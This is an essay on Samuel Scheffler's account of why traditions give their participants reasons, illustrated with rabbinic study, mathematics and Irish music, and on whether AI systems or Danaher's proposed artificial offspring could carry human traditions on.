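# Reasons that come from tradition, and whether AI systems can take part in human traditions

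## What is a tradition, and what is being asked about AI?

A tradition is a practice that many people carry on over several generations to preserve and extend something they value. Religions, sciences, crafts and styles of music all have traditions. In *The Afterlife*, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) describes participants in a tradition as holding its values in trust for those who come later, and he has argued elsewhere that belonging to a tradition gives people reasons for action that outsiders may lack. He was writing mainly about human successors. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems went on praying, proving theorems or composing after humans had stopped, the tradition might have gained new members, ended and left very good records behind, or turned into something else.

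### Three examples

Rabbinic study is the Jewish practice of reading and arguing over the Torah, the Talmud and the commentaries on them. The Talmud is a huge record of legal debate and storytelling that rabbis compiled in late antiquity. Students often work in pairs and dispute a passage aloud. A standard printed page has the ancient debate in the middle and medieval commentary around it, so students can read a line alongside the explanation by Rashi, an eleventh-century French rabbi. Study is a religious duty in itself, not just a way to learn the law. Avot, an early collection of rabbinic sayings, opens by tracing the Torah's transmission from Moses, who received it at Sinai, to Joshua, the elders, the prophets and onwards towards the rabbis.

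The topologist William Thurston's 1993 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* describes mathematics as something people do together and teach one another. In this way it resembles a tradition, though less obviously, because a theorem is true whoever proves it. Thurston wrote that one specialist can often explain the proof of an important theorem to another in the same subfield in minutes, while a lecture takes an hour and the published paper runs to 15 or 20 pages. Face to face, they gesture, draw and make sound effects. As part of a deliberately circular definition of mathematics, he defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics".

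Irish dance music consists of jigs, reels and other tunes that players have passed on by ear since the eighteenth century. According to *ballad singer*, an entry on a University of Southern California web platform, a musician may know hundreds of these tunes from memory, and new tunes sometimes enter the shared repertory. Players do much of their learning at sessions, where musicians gather in a pub, and the music magazine Songlines (2018) recommends sessions as one of the best ways to pick up tunes. *What is Irish Traditional Music?*, an introduction from the San Francisco Irish music society Cooley-Keegan CCE, attributes the music's structure, including its patterns of variation and repetition, partly to how human memory works.

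### What separates a tradition from a habit, a convention or an archive

These practices have little in common on the surface, but on Scheffler's account they share a purpose. In his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, he defined traditions as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" for longer than any one person or generation lasts. *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* (Kumar, 2018) quotes a looser description of Scheffler's, in which a tradition is a set of beliefs, customs, values and procedures that passes from one generation to the next. That description would include many things nobody is trying to keep, such as an accent or a way of holding a fork. The definition in the lectures excludes them because it requires the practice to have a preserving purpose.

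People can preserve a tradition while adding to it. Scheffler's essay "The Normativity of Tradition" (2010) describes a "custodial chain", a line of people through time who have each undertaken to preserve and extend the same values. A new commentary, theorem or reel can extend a tradition. God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, reprints long excerpts from the essay.

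The excerpts on God and the Good Life describe a practice that falls short of a tradition in this sense, in which everyone in a community goes to the beach on the same holiday. This coordinates nothing useful, since the roads jam and the beach fills up, but it saves people from deciding each year what to do. Scheffler calls it a collective habit. A convention, such as driving on the same side of the road, does coordinate people. Neither requires anyone to care about earlier or later generations.

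The line between conventions and traditions is not sharp, because Scheffler allows that any well-established convention is a tradition in an extended sense, and one practice can be both. Kumar uses the Sabbath to illustrate the benefit of a convention, since a whole community may gain if everybody rests on the same day. Wednesday would serve that purpose as well as Saturday, so coordination does not explain why an observant Jew would refuse to switch.

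Archives are harder to tell apart from traditions, since they too exist to preserve what people value, often for centuries. Scheffler says that people may value traditions in something like the way they value libraries and museums. But a tradition needs people who still do the things that a library only records. The Irish Traditional Music Archive (ITMA) describes its collecting, publishing and lecturing as work "in support of the living tradition", which suggests that the archive is not itself the tradition.

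Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising one another not to enter it. The papers stayed in print, but by 1993 he thought few people understood anything close to what had been the state of the art, although parts of the theory were still thriving. He partly blamed the papers, including his own, because they recorded conclusions without the background culture that a reader needed.

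This is Thurston's recollection of one subfield, and he had the impression that in some areas documents come much closer to carrying the life of the field. Rabbinic study probably relies on its texts more than geometry or fiddling does, but even a complete Talmud does not sustain the tradition unless people study it.

### Participants, custodians and curators

A participant is someone who belongs to a tradition and treats what it calls for as a reason for her to act. A fiddler is a participant if she plays a reel a certain way because the older players at her session play it that way. She does not have to follow the tradition every time, but she has to give it some weight when deciding what to do. In the account that Kumar draws from Scheffler, participants also see themselves as "collaborators in a shared enterprise".

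Every participant is also a custodian in Scheffler's sense, someone who holds inherited values in trust for later participants. Many Irish musicians similarly regard themselves as "keepers of the tradition", according to *Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* (2025), a paper about a computer system that writes variations on existing tunes.

A curator preserves a tradition's records, works or performances without taking its reasons as her own. The term is not Scheffler's, but his account of valuing explains what a curator can lack. To value something, for him, is more than to believe it valuable. The person who values it is also open to a range of emotions about it, feels that those emotions are merited, and treats certain facts about it as reasons to act. A curator may have the belief and nothing else. An atheist librarian can catalogue rabbinic manuscripts superbly,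 and can know what the law requires on every page, without feeling any pull to do it. (The roles can also meet in one person. An archivist who catalogues reels by day may play them at night.)

Scheffler calls the participants in a tradition its custodians, so in his vocabulary, calling an AI system a custodian grants it full membership. But someone who says that an AI system would be "only a custodian" of mathematics, or of Judaism, probably means a caretaker. In Scheffler's terms, that person doubts that the system would be more than a curator.

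### The question about AI

Now take the case in full. Humans have died out, or they are still alive and have given up the practice. AI systems continue. Some recite the daily prayers and write new commentary on the Talmud. Others prove theorems and send them to one another, or compose reels and play them in sessions that no person attends. Three descriptions are open:

- The AI systems are a new generation of participants. The membership has changed, as it does whenever old members die, and the tradition carries on.
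- They are curators. The tradition ended with its last human participant, and what continues is upkeep, even if the upkeep includes flawless performances.
- They have founded an offshoot, a new tradition that descends from the old one but is no longer the same tradition. American old-time fiddling stands in roughly this relation to the Irish and Scottish playing from which it partly descends.

Whether AI systems can take part may depend on the tradition. Someone could hold that a machine that proves theorems would be a mathematician, but that a machine that prays would not be a Jew.

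Scheffler defines traditions as *human* practices, but he does not use the word "human" to rule out other participants. In a footnote to the same lectures, he considers nonhuman persons who share our values and try to perpetuate our traditions, and he thinks they might offer some consolation if humans were about to disappear. John Danaher, a philosopher at Galway, goes much further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that people need successors who are roughly like them in life and outlook, including in their willingness to preserve and build on knowledge, art and other traditions. Genetic kinship does not matter on this view, so artificial beings could be a new generation in the full sense.

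### Why the choice matters to people now

The dispute about how to describe a world without human practitioners is relevant to living people because it concerns what participants in a tradition hope for. Scheffler observes that to value something is very nearly to want it to last. People can't personally preserve what they value after they die, but a tradition lets them rely on successors who will share their values.

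Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to find out how much depends on there being successors. Humanity has become infertile, and the last generation grows old without anyone having to die early. Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He lists activities whose point is partly to sustain a tradition among those at risk, since the end of human life would defeat that purpose.

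That world could also have a perfect archive, with every manuscript, proof and recording kept in a vault that will stay dry for a million years. The vault would probably not give a Talmud teacher in the last generation what she had hoped for, which was students. If humans had merely stopped practising, their grandchildren might go back to the vault and begin again, but in this world nobody is left to do that. AI curators would improve on the vault in many ways, such as by repairing the manuscripts and performing the tunes, but they would not be later participants either.

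A false belief that the machines would be participants would not give people what they want either. Scheffler imagines a drug that would give people in the infertile world a false belief in a human future. He expects that offering them the drug would not persuade them that their activities were about to become valuable again. The same reasoning applies to a false belief in AI heirs.

Danaher bases his case for creating artificial offspring on the meaning the project would add to the lives of people living now, not on any benefit to the offspring.

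Scheffler acknowledges that all of this depends on guesses about how people would react to circumstances nobody has faced, and he does not claim that everyone shares the attitudes he describes. For example, a fiddler who plays only for an evening's enjoyment may not mind whether anyone still plays in 2200.

### Today's systems and possible future ones

It is easy to confuse questions about existing AI systems with questions about systems that somebody might one day build. Irish music offers a small example involving an existing system. The researchers Bob Sturm and Ben-Tal produced audio versions of more than 35,000 computer-generated tunes and streamed them on a website called The Endless Traditional Music Session, with a new random set of seven every five minutes. They meant it as a humorous exercise. When they announced it on the forum of the site that had supplied their data, most of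 the replies were critical, and one player found the results "rather dull".

Sturm, in *KTH AIxMusic Garden*, asks whether he is "polluting living traditions" with such work. He reports that some people think a good tune is good wherever it came from, while others are horrified. Part of the objection may concern credit. *Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* notes how much the community cares about where a tune comes from. Its system therefore builds each new tune from a single older one, so that the original and any known composer can still be identified.

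Two researchers used the generator behind the Endless Session as a tool, and the players complained to the researchers about it, so the generator was arguably neither a participant nor a curator. The dullness of its tunes has little bearing on its status, because a dull human composer can still belong to the tradition, and a program could produce splendid reels without treating anything as a reason.

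*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of slow, cumulative AI development, argues that AI could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in the evolution of culture, and that AI systems might come to participate in culture "essentially independently". This is one way people could stop practising a tradition without dying out. But "participate" here means that the systems shape ideas and language and exchange messages with one another. They could do this without treating what a tradition calls for as a reason, so the forecast could come true in a world with no participants left in the stricter sense.

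Danaher's artificial offspring are participants of the stricter kind more or less by definition, because he describes beings with a framework of values similar to ours and then argues that such beings are possible. His argument is about future beings, so it would not be refuted if no present language model acted on a tradition's reasons, and it cannot show that a present model is anyone's heir.

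## Why does belonging to a tradition give people reasons?

A participant in a tradition treats what it calls for as a reason to act, but she might be mistaken. People also treat horoscopes as reasons, and they often say "we have always done it this way" when they can't think of a better answer. In "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler tries to show that participants are often right, and that they have some reasons an outsider lacks.

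### The reductive dilemma

Scheffler argues that the bare fact that people did something in the past is no reason to do it again. If it were, every act that anyone has ever performed would give us a reason to do something similar, which is absurd. A fiddler who plays each part of a reel twice because that is the tradition might explain that players have always done so, but on Scheffler's argument that fact alone gives her no reason to do the same.

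She could say instead that the repeat gives the dancers time to finish a figure. That is a good reason, but it doesn't depend on the tradition. Someone who had never heard of Irish music and wanted to help the dancers would have the same reason.

A traditional reason is one that rests on the fact that a tradition calls for something. Such a reason seems to be either no reason at all or really a reason of some other kind. Scheffler calls this the reductive dilemma, and God and the Good Life illustrates it with American customs. Notre Dame's band plays the fight song after every touchdown because that is how the university has always celebrated touchdowns, yet people often drop old customs. The Fourth of July celebrates liberty, but Americans could honour liberty in their policymaking or everyday life without a holiday.

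If the dilemma is sound, the fiddler can pass on tunes and values to her successors, but she can't give them any reasons that a stranger with the same values doesn't also have. Scheffler answers by listing twelve considerations that may count in favour of following a tradition, though not all of them need apply to every tradition.

### Seven everyday reasons

Convention is the simplest way a tradition gives people reasons. A pub music session could meet on any night, but once everybody comes on Tuesdays, a fiddler who wants company has a reason to come on Tuesday.

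Habit saves people from having to decide again, as when they go back to the same crowded beach each holiday. In *Four epistemic reasons to consult religious traditions*, Kramm applies this to Friday prayer, where practising Muslims can find spiritual consolation without first having to work out what to do. Scheffler calls past practice a "defeasible guide", so people can abandon it when it stops serving them.

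A long tradition also stores more experience than one person could gather in a lifetime. He calls this consideration wisdom. A boatbuilder might keep using an awkward joint whose purpose she doesn't know, reasoning that earlier builders would probably have dropped it if it had none.

A tradition can guide people from a value to a decision. Most people agree that they should give to charity, but that principle doesn't settle how much to give, to whom or when. Kumar reports Scheffler's view that this open-endedness can be a burden. Scheffler's own example is the timing of gifts. A tradition that sets a season for giving relieves its members of one decision and probably makes them more likely to give.

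Scheffler also thinks that people can value a tradition for itself, not just for its usefulness, roughly as they value a cathedral or a museum. A calligrapher who values her tradition may grind her own ink because the tradition calls for it, even though bottled ink is just as black. A visitor to a calligraphy exhibition may agree that the tradition is valuable and still have no reason to grind ink. Scheffler suggests that valuing a tradition may partly consist in seeing such reasons.

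People feel loyalty to particular people. A man who has lost most of his faith might fast on Yom Kippur because his father did and it mattered to his father. Many traditions also teach loyalty as a value, so they strengthen one of the motives people already have for keeping to them.

A tradition can give someone reasons of integrity because it has helped make her who she is. Traditions usually embody values, and someone who grew up in one may find that she holds those values too. For example, a woman raised as a Quaker might still refuse to swear an oath in court years after she stopped going to meeting, even though she knows that she could. In a phrase of Scheffler's that Kumar quotes, she might be "unrecognizable to herself" without the values behind her refusal.

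Scheffler thinks these seven are enough to defeat the dilemma, because they give people reasons beyond mere repetition and some of them don't apply to outsiders. But wisdom is a weaker reason to belong to a tradition than it looks. Kramm distinguishes maintaining a tradition from consulting it, and anyone can consult it. The Rule of St Benedict, a sixth-century code for monks, contains advice on leadership that a company director could follow without having any reason to enter a monastery. Kramm points out that a tradition's survival is also poor evidence of its wisdom if its leaders silenced the people who would have tested it. He quotes Joseph Heath, who defends learning from tradition, as conceding that in some respects tradition may be only "the accumulation of generations of prejudice".

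### The same coffee every morning

The other five considerations concern time. Scheffler introduces them with the example of a customer who goes to a café each morning and orders the same coffee and pastry. She enjoys the regularity as well as the coffee. She enjoys the regularity more if the barista knows her order without asking. Scheffler offers three tentative explanations.

The first starts from the fact that people have little control over their movement through time. They can walk across a room and back, but they move through time at one rate and in one direction, and the only thing they can influence is when they die. Many badly want to revisit the past or see the future, but they can only remember and imagine. Because visits to the café are so alike, the date of any one visit stops mattering much. For a few minutes the customer feels in touch with earlier and later stages of her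 life, which Scheffler calls "quasi-mobility".

His second explanation is that "we are all homeless in time". For Scheffler, a person's home is a place where she has a claim to return, is able to return, and is treated by others as belonging. Nobody can have a home of this kind in a stretch of time. A woman who was happy in the summer of 1995 can go back to the house where she spent it, but not to that summer. A routine is the nearest substitute, because it can make half past eight each morning *her* time. Scheffler describes the routine as a corridor running through the succession of days, and he calls this domesticating time.

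The third explanation is that by repeating acts that express her tastes and values, a person produces evidence that she exists beyond the present moment. She needs this evidence to be confident that she persists, because the past has gone and the future hasn't arrived. If she regularly buys the same pastry, a barista who reaches for it before she orders gives her independent confirmation.

A person who regularly follows a tradition also has a routine, and gets all these benefits from it. Someone who says an old evening prayer is doing what others did before she was born and what she expects others to do after she dies, so her quasi-mobility extends beyond her lifetime, which the café routine couldn't offer. Traditions also mark out time with festivals, fasts and seasons, which give her a home in time that she shares with others. Scheffler compares the appeal of sharing it to the preference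 many people have for living with others. Like the barista, fellow participants can vouch for a person's persistence, as cousins can for a woman who has asked the same question at the same Passover table for forty years.

Not everyone will recognise the problem that these routines are meant to solve. Scheffler returns to it in *One Life to Lead* (2025), where he observes that people always live in the present although most of their lives lie in the past or the future. He calls the difficulty of reconciling these facts "temporal dissonance". Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, writes that he is "not gripped by this problem". He thinks that people's present emotions and attitudes, many of which Scheffler himself describes, already connect them to their pasts and futures. If Nagel is right, a home in time comforts some people but not others. That would limit how many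 people have these reasons, but Scheffler claims only that the need is strong for many.

### The custodial chain

The last two considerations have no real counterpart in the café. Suppose a piper learned a slow air from an old neighbour, who had it from his aunt, and the piper now teaches it to a ten-year-old girl. The piper has inherited something that other people took the trouble to keep, and has reason to hope that it will outlast her.

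That makes her part of a custodial chain, and Scheffler thinks that belonging to one changes how people see the time before their birth and after their death. Otherwise, the centuries before her birth might have seemed to the piper "nothing but an eternal void". Instead, they contain people who looked after something she loves, and her own role as heir and custodian gives her life an importance it would otherwise lack. People will go on looking after it in the centuries after her death, so her death seems to matter less.

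Scheffler is careful to write about the *perceived* significance of life and death. He doesn't say that the girl's knowing the tune makes the piper's death an objectively smaller loss.

The two directions are connected. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, argues that the reasons a tradition adds to an activity's own worth have force for one generation if its members think later generations will carry them on. People value living within a tradition partly for the link with those who will follow. Dees writes that the thought of somebody breaking that link "feels like a betrayal".

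### Which reasons need the generations?

Scheffler concludes that "many" of the twelve depend on the tradition being a collaborative enterprise of many people over several generations. He has good reason not to say "all", since some of them applied to the café customer, who was acting on her own. In his review of *Equality and Tradition*, the book that contains the essay, Garthoff admires the list but notes that Scheffler doesn't try to explain fully how its items are connected.

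One way to sort these reasons is to imagine that the history is false. Kramm mentions that the historian Eric Hobsbawm showed many supposedly age-old traditions to be fairly recent and to have served nationalist ends. Suppose the people of a town learn that someone invented their ancient harvest festival thirty years ago and forged the records. They would still have some of their reasons for keeping it, but not all. By Dees's standard the festival was never a tradition, because he doesn't count practices that are only one generation old. Now suppose that the history is genuine, but everyone knows that nobody will keep the festival after the present townspeople die.

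| Consideration | If the past is a forgery | If nobody will follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convention | Survives | Survives |
| Habit | Survives | Survives |
| Wisdom | Mostly lost | Survives |
| Guidance | Survives in part | Survives |
| Value | Mostly lost | Survives, with regret |
| Loyalty | Survives only towards people who really kept the festival | Survives |
| Integrity | Probably survives | Survives |
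| Moving in time | Reaches back thirty years at most | Reaches backwards only |
| A home in time | Survives | Survives |
| Confirming that one persists | Survives | Survives |
| Significance of one's life | Mostly lost | Survives for heirs, not for custodians |
| Significance of one's death | Survives | Lost |

Some of these entries are debatable. A townswoman may have absorbed the festival's values so deeply that the forgery makes no difference to her, or she may feel that she has built her identity on a lie. Convention, habit and the confirmation of the self, however, clearly still apply after both changes. They are real reasons to keep the festival, and better ones than mere repetition, but they are also reasons to keep any pleasant routine that neighbours share, even a new one.

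The reasons that most clearly answer the dilemma are those that either change would weaken. The piper's reason to keep the slow air alive depends on what earlier players were trying to do, which was to keep the tune for people like her, so it is more than "they played it, so I should". It also depends on more than the tune's beauty. If a stranger happened to compose the same melody, it would be just as beautiful, but nobody would have entrusted it to him. The piper's reason requires the actual history and some prospect of a future. Scheffler writes that the existence of the tradition gives participants "reasons that they would not otherwise have".

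### Should people value a tradition for its own sake?

Kumar grants that people follow traditions for Scheffler's reasons, but he doubts those reasons show that it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The question matters to him because Scheffler had earlier defended a moderate cosmopolitanism, on which people may have special responsibilities to their own communities within limits set by the interests of humanity at large. If tradition is only a means, it is hard to see why a cosmopolitan should give it a special place.

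Kumar's main complaint is that much of the list looks instrumental. Conventions coordinate people and habits save them thought, and both sound like means to something else. Scheffler needs these benefits to be part of human flourishing, which is made up of things that people value for their own sake. Kumar argues that Scheffler hasn't ruled out that they are means to flourishing, as ways to get peace of mind or good relationships.

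He makes a similar point about stored experience, which seems valuable only when it helps people judge situations that are often new. Not all accumulation is good, he adds, citing the cumulative effect of crime. Guidance also loses its point if a culture rejects the values that guidance was meant to apply. The comparison with libraries doesn't persuade him either, because a library is valuable for the use people make of it, and a tradition is partly a record of practical bargains in which political power may have counted for more than reason.

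He thinks loyalty and integrity fail as explanations in another way. The man who fasts for his father's sake may be showing that he values his father, which explains little about the fast. And people identify with only some of a tradition's values, so those values may supply all of their reasons, and the dilemma returns.

Scheffler can easily reply that his essay explicitly sets aside whether traditional reasons "can ever be binding or obligatory," though he calls the question important. Kumar acknowledges this and asks readers not to take his paper as a direct criticism of Scheffler.

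But that reply concedes too much if it makes the essay a piece of psychology. Scheffler concludes that traditions give participants reasons, not merely that participants think they do. Garthoff also takes him to be arguing that traditional practices have normatively significant features. People can have a reason to do something without being bound to do it. A friend's concert gives someone a reason to go, but it isn't irrational for her to stay home with a book. Kumar treats the question about binding reasons as equivalent to his own question about what it is rational to value, which seems to conflate the two.

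The dilemma also requires less than Kumar does. It requires only a reason that depends on the tradition, and an instrumental reason can depend on it too. If the only boatbuilding know-how on an island came down through twelve generations of builders, an islander who wants a sound boat has a reason to build as they did. Her reason is instrumental, but she wouldn't have it without those generations.

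Benefiting from a tradition doesn't discredit people who value it for its own sake. According to Kumar, Scheffler admits that traditions benefit their followers, but denies that the followers are motivated by those benefits. Followers probably get some of the benefits only if they aren't motivated by them. A woman who took up Talmud study purely to feel better about dying would probably get little comfort from the thought of future students, because she wouldn't care whether they studied.

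This still doesn't show that caring about the study is rational, and Kumar's challenge has some force here. He considers the reply that people may come to value traditions the way John Stuart Mill observed they can come to value money, first for what it buys and then for itself. Kumar answers that someone would have to defend this analogy. One difficulty is that the miser is the usual example of a person who is wrong to value money for itself.

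The objection from integrity is only half right. If the lapsed Quaker had kept only honesty, she would have the same reason to be honest as everybody else. But plenty of honest people swear oaths, so honesty in general doesn't explain why she refuses to. She refuses because she kept the value in the form her tradition gave it.

Bad traditions make Kumar's question urgent. A cruel tradition can also have conventions, loyalties and a custodial chain, so if the twelve considerations were enough by themselves, they would support continuing it. Kumar mentions the long histories of racial discrimination and gender violence as cases where traditional valuations failed under scrutiny. Dees had an ancestor who served as a wheelwright in a Confederate cavalry regiment, and he thinks he has no reason to carry on any tradition that might have come down from that ancestor, because the Confederate cause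 was to preserve slavery. On this view, the extra reasons that come from belonging count only when what the tradition preserves is worth preserving, which nothing in Scheffler's list guarantees.

Dees also offers a modest answer to the question Scheffler left open. Dees argues that later generations have at most a weak obligation to *follow* a sound tradition, since a stronger one would give the dead control over their lives. They do have an obligation to respect it, which means giving it some weight and considering what they would lose before they discard it, though a participant could accept this obligation and still leave.

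### Would a family do as well?

Kumar has a separate objection to the considerations about time. People who want continuity with the past and future could reflect that they share genetic material with their ancestors and descendants. They could also look to their families, which, like traditions, give people a home in time, draw them out of themselves and soften the prospect of death. Traditions usually include more people than families do, but Kumar doesn't see why the number should matter. He also wonders whether people who can't celebrate Christmas miss the festival or the company.

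Genes are the weakest rival. They pass from parent to child whether or not anybody cares about them, while members of a custodial chain have committed to preserving something. Kumar anticipates this objection and replies that reproduction also takes deliberate effort, such as finding a mate. But people who make that effort mostly want a partner or a child, and few are trying to preserve a stretch of DNA. A dynasty that married and had children to keep up a bloodline, generation after generation, would have something very like a tradition.

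Families are a better rival. Scheffler's definition of tradition excludes family customs that may not last for generations, but that exclusion alone doesn't solve the problem. A family that has handed down a craft or a way of keeping the Sabbath for two hundred years is a small chain of custodians, so it supports his account. A family that hands down nothing in particular may still give its members as strong a sense of place as any church could, and Scheffler can accept this without giving up his account.

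He can admit it because a reason doesn't disappear when something else could have met the same need. A man who might have been equally happy in a different marriage still has reasons to look after his wife. On Scheffler's later account of valuing, which the London Review of Books quotes, people who value a thing see themselves as having reasons about it that they don't have about other valuable things of the same kind. Dees borrows a similar idea from the philosopher Steven Wall, who compares a tradition to the choice of a career. Several careers might have suited someone, but once she has chosen one, she has a good though not overriding reason to continue. These points don't prove that it was rational to become attached in the first place, but they explain why the existence of alternatives doesn't show that it was a mistake.

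Kumar's last rival is a chain that covers the whole of humanity. He imagines a cosmopolitan who refuses to confine herself to a single tradition, and an artist who finds her forebears in a culture far from her own. The artist poses little difficulty for Scheffler, because he accepts that people are free to move beyond the traditions of their birth, and she has joined a chain by adoption. The cosmopolitan is harder to answer, and Scheffler has since come somewhat closer to her view. In *One Life to Lead*, he describes people as participants in "an ongoing chain of generations", who pass on knowledge, skills, values and understanding from their ancestors to their descendants.

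People play that part "wittingly or unwittingly", he writes, so the larger chain is looser than the custodial chain of the earlier essay, whose members have taken on the care of something. The larger chain may well do as much for a person's sense of her place in time, but it gives her much less to act on, because humanity as a whole doesn't keep the same fasts or play the same reels. She has to belong to a narrower tradition to have a reason to fast on one day rather than another, or to play the second part of a reel twice.

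## Do those who carry a tradition on have to be human?

A piper who teaches a slow air to a ten-year-old hopes that players will still know it long after her death. Her hope doesn't obviously depend on those players being human. But people have only ever handed traditions on to other people, so they have never had to work out whether they want human heirs or any heirs who care about the same things.

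### What participants want from the future

In his Tanner Lectures, Scheffler describes two wishes that death frustrates. People want to look after what they value, and they want what he calls a "personalized relation to the future", which means being able to think of the future as a place where they would still fit in. A woman who expects her friends to outlive her can picture the world after her death as more like a party she had to leave early than a roomful of strangers.

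A tradition has more resources for preserving things than any one person, and its members can think of their successors as people who will share their values.

Scheffler uses two imagined disasters to find out how much people rely on this. In the first, each reader is to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, although it wouldn't shorten their own lives. Their traditions would end too, so anyone trying to keep one going would know in advance that she would fail. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, gives rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking as examples. People may take up such things for fun, but those who stick with them tend to start caring whether anyone will carry them on.

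The asteroid also kills people's children and friends, and horror at those deaths could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to the infertile world of *The Children of Men*, where nobody dies early and the missing successors are no one in particular. Horror at the early deaths of loved ones can't explain the loss of confidence he predicts there.

He considers the reply that the last generation would only be worried about who will nurse them in old age, and imagines giving them robot carers. He doesn't find it credible that the robots would make people calm about the end of humanity. But he gives the robots no values and no interest in anybody's traditions, so we can't learn from the example how people would feel about machines that had both.

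### Is "human" part of the definition?

Scheffler defines traditions as "human practices" and adds that human beings devised them to satisfy a human impulse. Read strictly, this definition implies that AI systems that recited the daily prayers wouldn't be continuing a tradition, because only humans can have one.

The word "human" in "human practices" may describe where a practice comes from without limiting who can take part. French cooking is still French cooking when a chef in Osaka does it. "Human practices" could likewise mean practices that humans began and shaped.

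Scheffler had little reason to choose between these readings. He says in a footnote that his main text treats "human beings" and "people" as equivalent, though many philosophers think there could be nonhuman persons. He then supposes that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman person will suddenly emerge. If this restored people's confidence in what they were doing, perhaps they care that there are persons, and if it didn't, perhaps they care that there are humans. Or perhaps they care about having successors who share their values and try to perpetuate their traditions, in which case human survival is neither necessary nor sufficient. He writes that nonhuman persons with our values "might do just as well".

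That suggestion would be odd if his definition excluded nonhumans. He says only that the successors would *seek* to perpetuate our traditions, which they could do even if they were unable to succeed, but he doesn't mention anything that would prevent their success. So the word "human" is probably in his definition because every known tradition has had human members.

His doubts are about whether people would be satisfied. He thinks most people hope that later generations will share their most important values, but also want humans to survive, even knowing that human values will change in ways they wouldn't welcome. He doubts that the new species would seem just as good to them, partly because he doubts it would give them a personalized relation to the future. He could be right about all this even if the new species carried the traditions on perfectly well. A fiddler, for example, might agree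 that the new species would look after the music well and still wish that humans were doing it.

Someone could argue from descent that those who carry a tradition on must be human. Crocker (2021), in a blog post on Scheffler's views about future generations, picks out a passing remark that generations are ultimately made up of individuals with their ancestors and descendants. This is true of families, but the next generation in a tradition often consists of pupils, apprentices and converts. The piper, for example, learned her slow air from a neighbour. Scheffler himself says that relationships other than those with biological descendants can also personalize the future.

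### Danaher's case for artificial offspring

Danaher drops the word "human" at the outset. Scheffler's "collective afterlife" is the survival of other human beings after one's own death. Danaher redefines it as the survival of "human-like beings" in conditions roughly like ours, and then argues as follows:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's present lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives their lives meaning.
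3. So they have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning than having biological children is.
5. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

The first premise is Scheffler's, with the substitution made. Danaher doesn't defend the intuitions behind it at length, and he accepts that readers who lack them won't be persuaded. The second premise gives only a prudential reason, which other obligations might outweigh. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, which claims both that artificial heirs could do the job and that they could do it better than children.

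Danaher thinks artificial offspring could carry on a tradition because heirs need only share our general outlook, including our interest in traditions. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, with his emotion chip installed, since sharing human values may require emotion. Scheffler's account of valuing would also require it. Data builds a daughter in one episode, and Danaher counts her as artificial offspring too, so the line could continue beyond one generation.

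AI systems might carry on a tradition better than humans because they would be tougher. They could work without tiring, resist disease, and leave the solar system before the sun destroys the earth. Creating them would also avoid some ethical problems of having children, such as the unequal burden on women. Danaher wants their abilities to be at most slightly beyond the human range, so that they don't become too different to care about human projects.

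This toughness isn't entirely good for traditions. He suggests that artificial offspring could live indefinitely. Players who expected to live for a million years could keep the reels going by themselves and would have much less need to teach anyone, although accidents might still give them a reason to.

Danaher answers several objections to the claim that artificial heirs could carry on a tradition at all. The first is that a biological connection to our heirs matters. He replies that Scheffler's thought experiments show it doesn't, but this is doubtful for reasons given below.

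The second concerns sentience, the capacity to have experiences. Danaher thinks sentience in future generations is probably valuable. But nobody can directly check whether another human is conscious, so people have to judge by analogy and outward behaviour. He would apply the same test to artificial offspring. If they passed, the possibility that they felt nothing should trouble us no more than the possibility that all future humans will be "philosophical zombies", which behave like us but have no experiences.

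The comparison favours machines too much. People expect a newborn to have experiences partly because her body and brain are like theirs. With a machine they would have to rely much more on behaviour, and that behaviour would be weaker evidence if engineers had built the machine to behave like a person.

The third objection is that human bodies shape human thought, so beings with very different bodies might not share our values. Danaher replies that engineers could give artificial offspring bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering have little to do with biological needs. If the offspring still missed out on some values, they might make up for it by succeeding at projects at which we have failed.

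His second reply is plausible for proving theorems, but not for fasting. One of the advantages he claims for artificial offspring is that they needn't feel hunger, and going without food on Yom Kippur means little to someone who never eats. Cajun cooking raises a similar problem. His third reply is about whether the future would be better overall, which doesn't save any particular tradition, since a world with more theorems could be better overall and still have lost Cajun cooking.

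The last objection is that such beings may be a long way off. Danaher replies that robotics and AI have been advancing quickly. He adds that the project can add meaning to people's lives even if nobody alive now sees the offspring arrive, as long as humanity is committed to it and very likely to succeed.

### What the infertile world can't show

Danaher bases his view that genetic kinship doesn't matter on the thought experiment of an infertile world. He thinks people there miss later beings with certain general characteristics, and he finds it implausible that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is the characteristic that matters.

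But in that world, nobody comes after the last generation. People there lose their human successors, their descendants and the future keepers of their traditions all at once, so we can't tell from their despair which loss caused it. The case supports the narrower conclusion that people care about the future of more than those they already love, but it doesn't show that non-human successors would matter to them as much as human ones.

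In a more direct test, Danaher imagines that the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with hopes and values much like ours, and that a meteor or a global computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He thinks this would cause as much despair as Scheffler's original story, and concludes that people can be as invested in artificial heirs as in human ones.

This brings back the problem with the asteroid. In the story, a whole generation of beings who have hopes dies, and that would be horrible whether or not they were anyone's heirs. A better version would have the factories stop and every existing android live out its normal span. Even if people found that just as upsetting, they might only be dreading the loss of their last heirs while wishing they had human ones.

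To show that artificial heirs are as good as human ones, Danaher needs to compare the two. Scheffler makes roughly that comparison in his footnote, and his guess goes against Danaher, though he says that such questions about how people would react are extremely difficult to answer.

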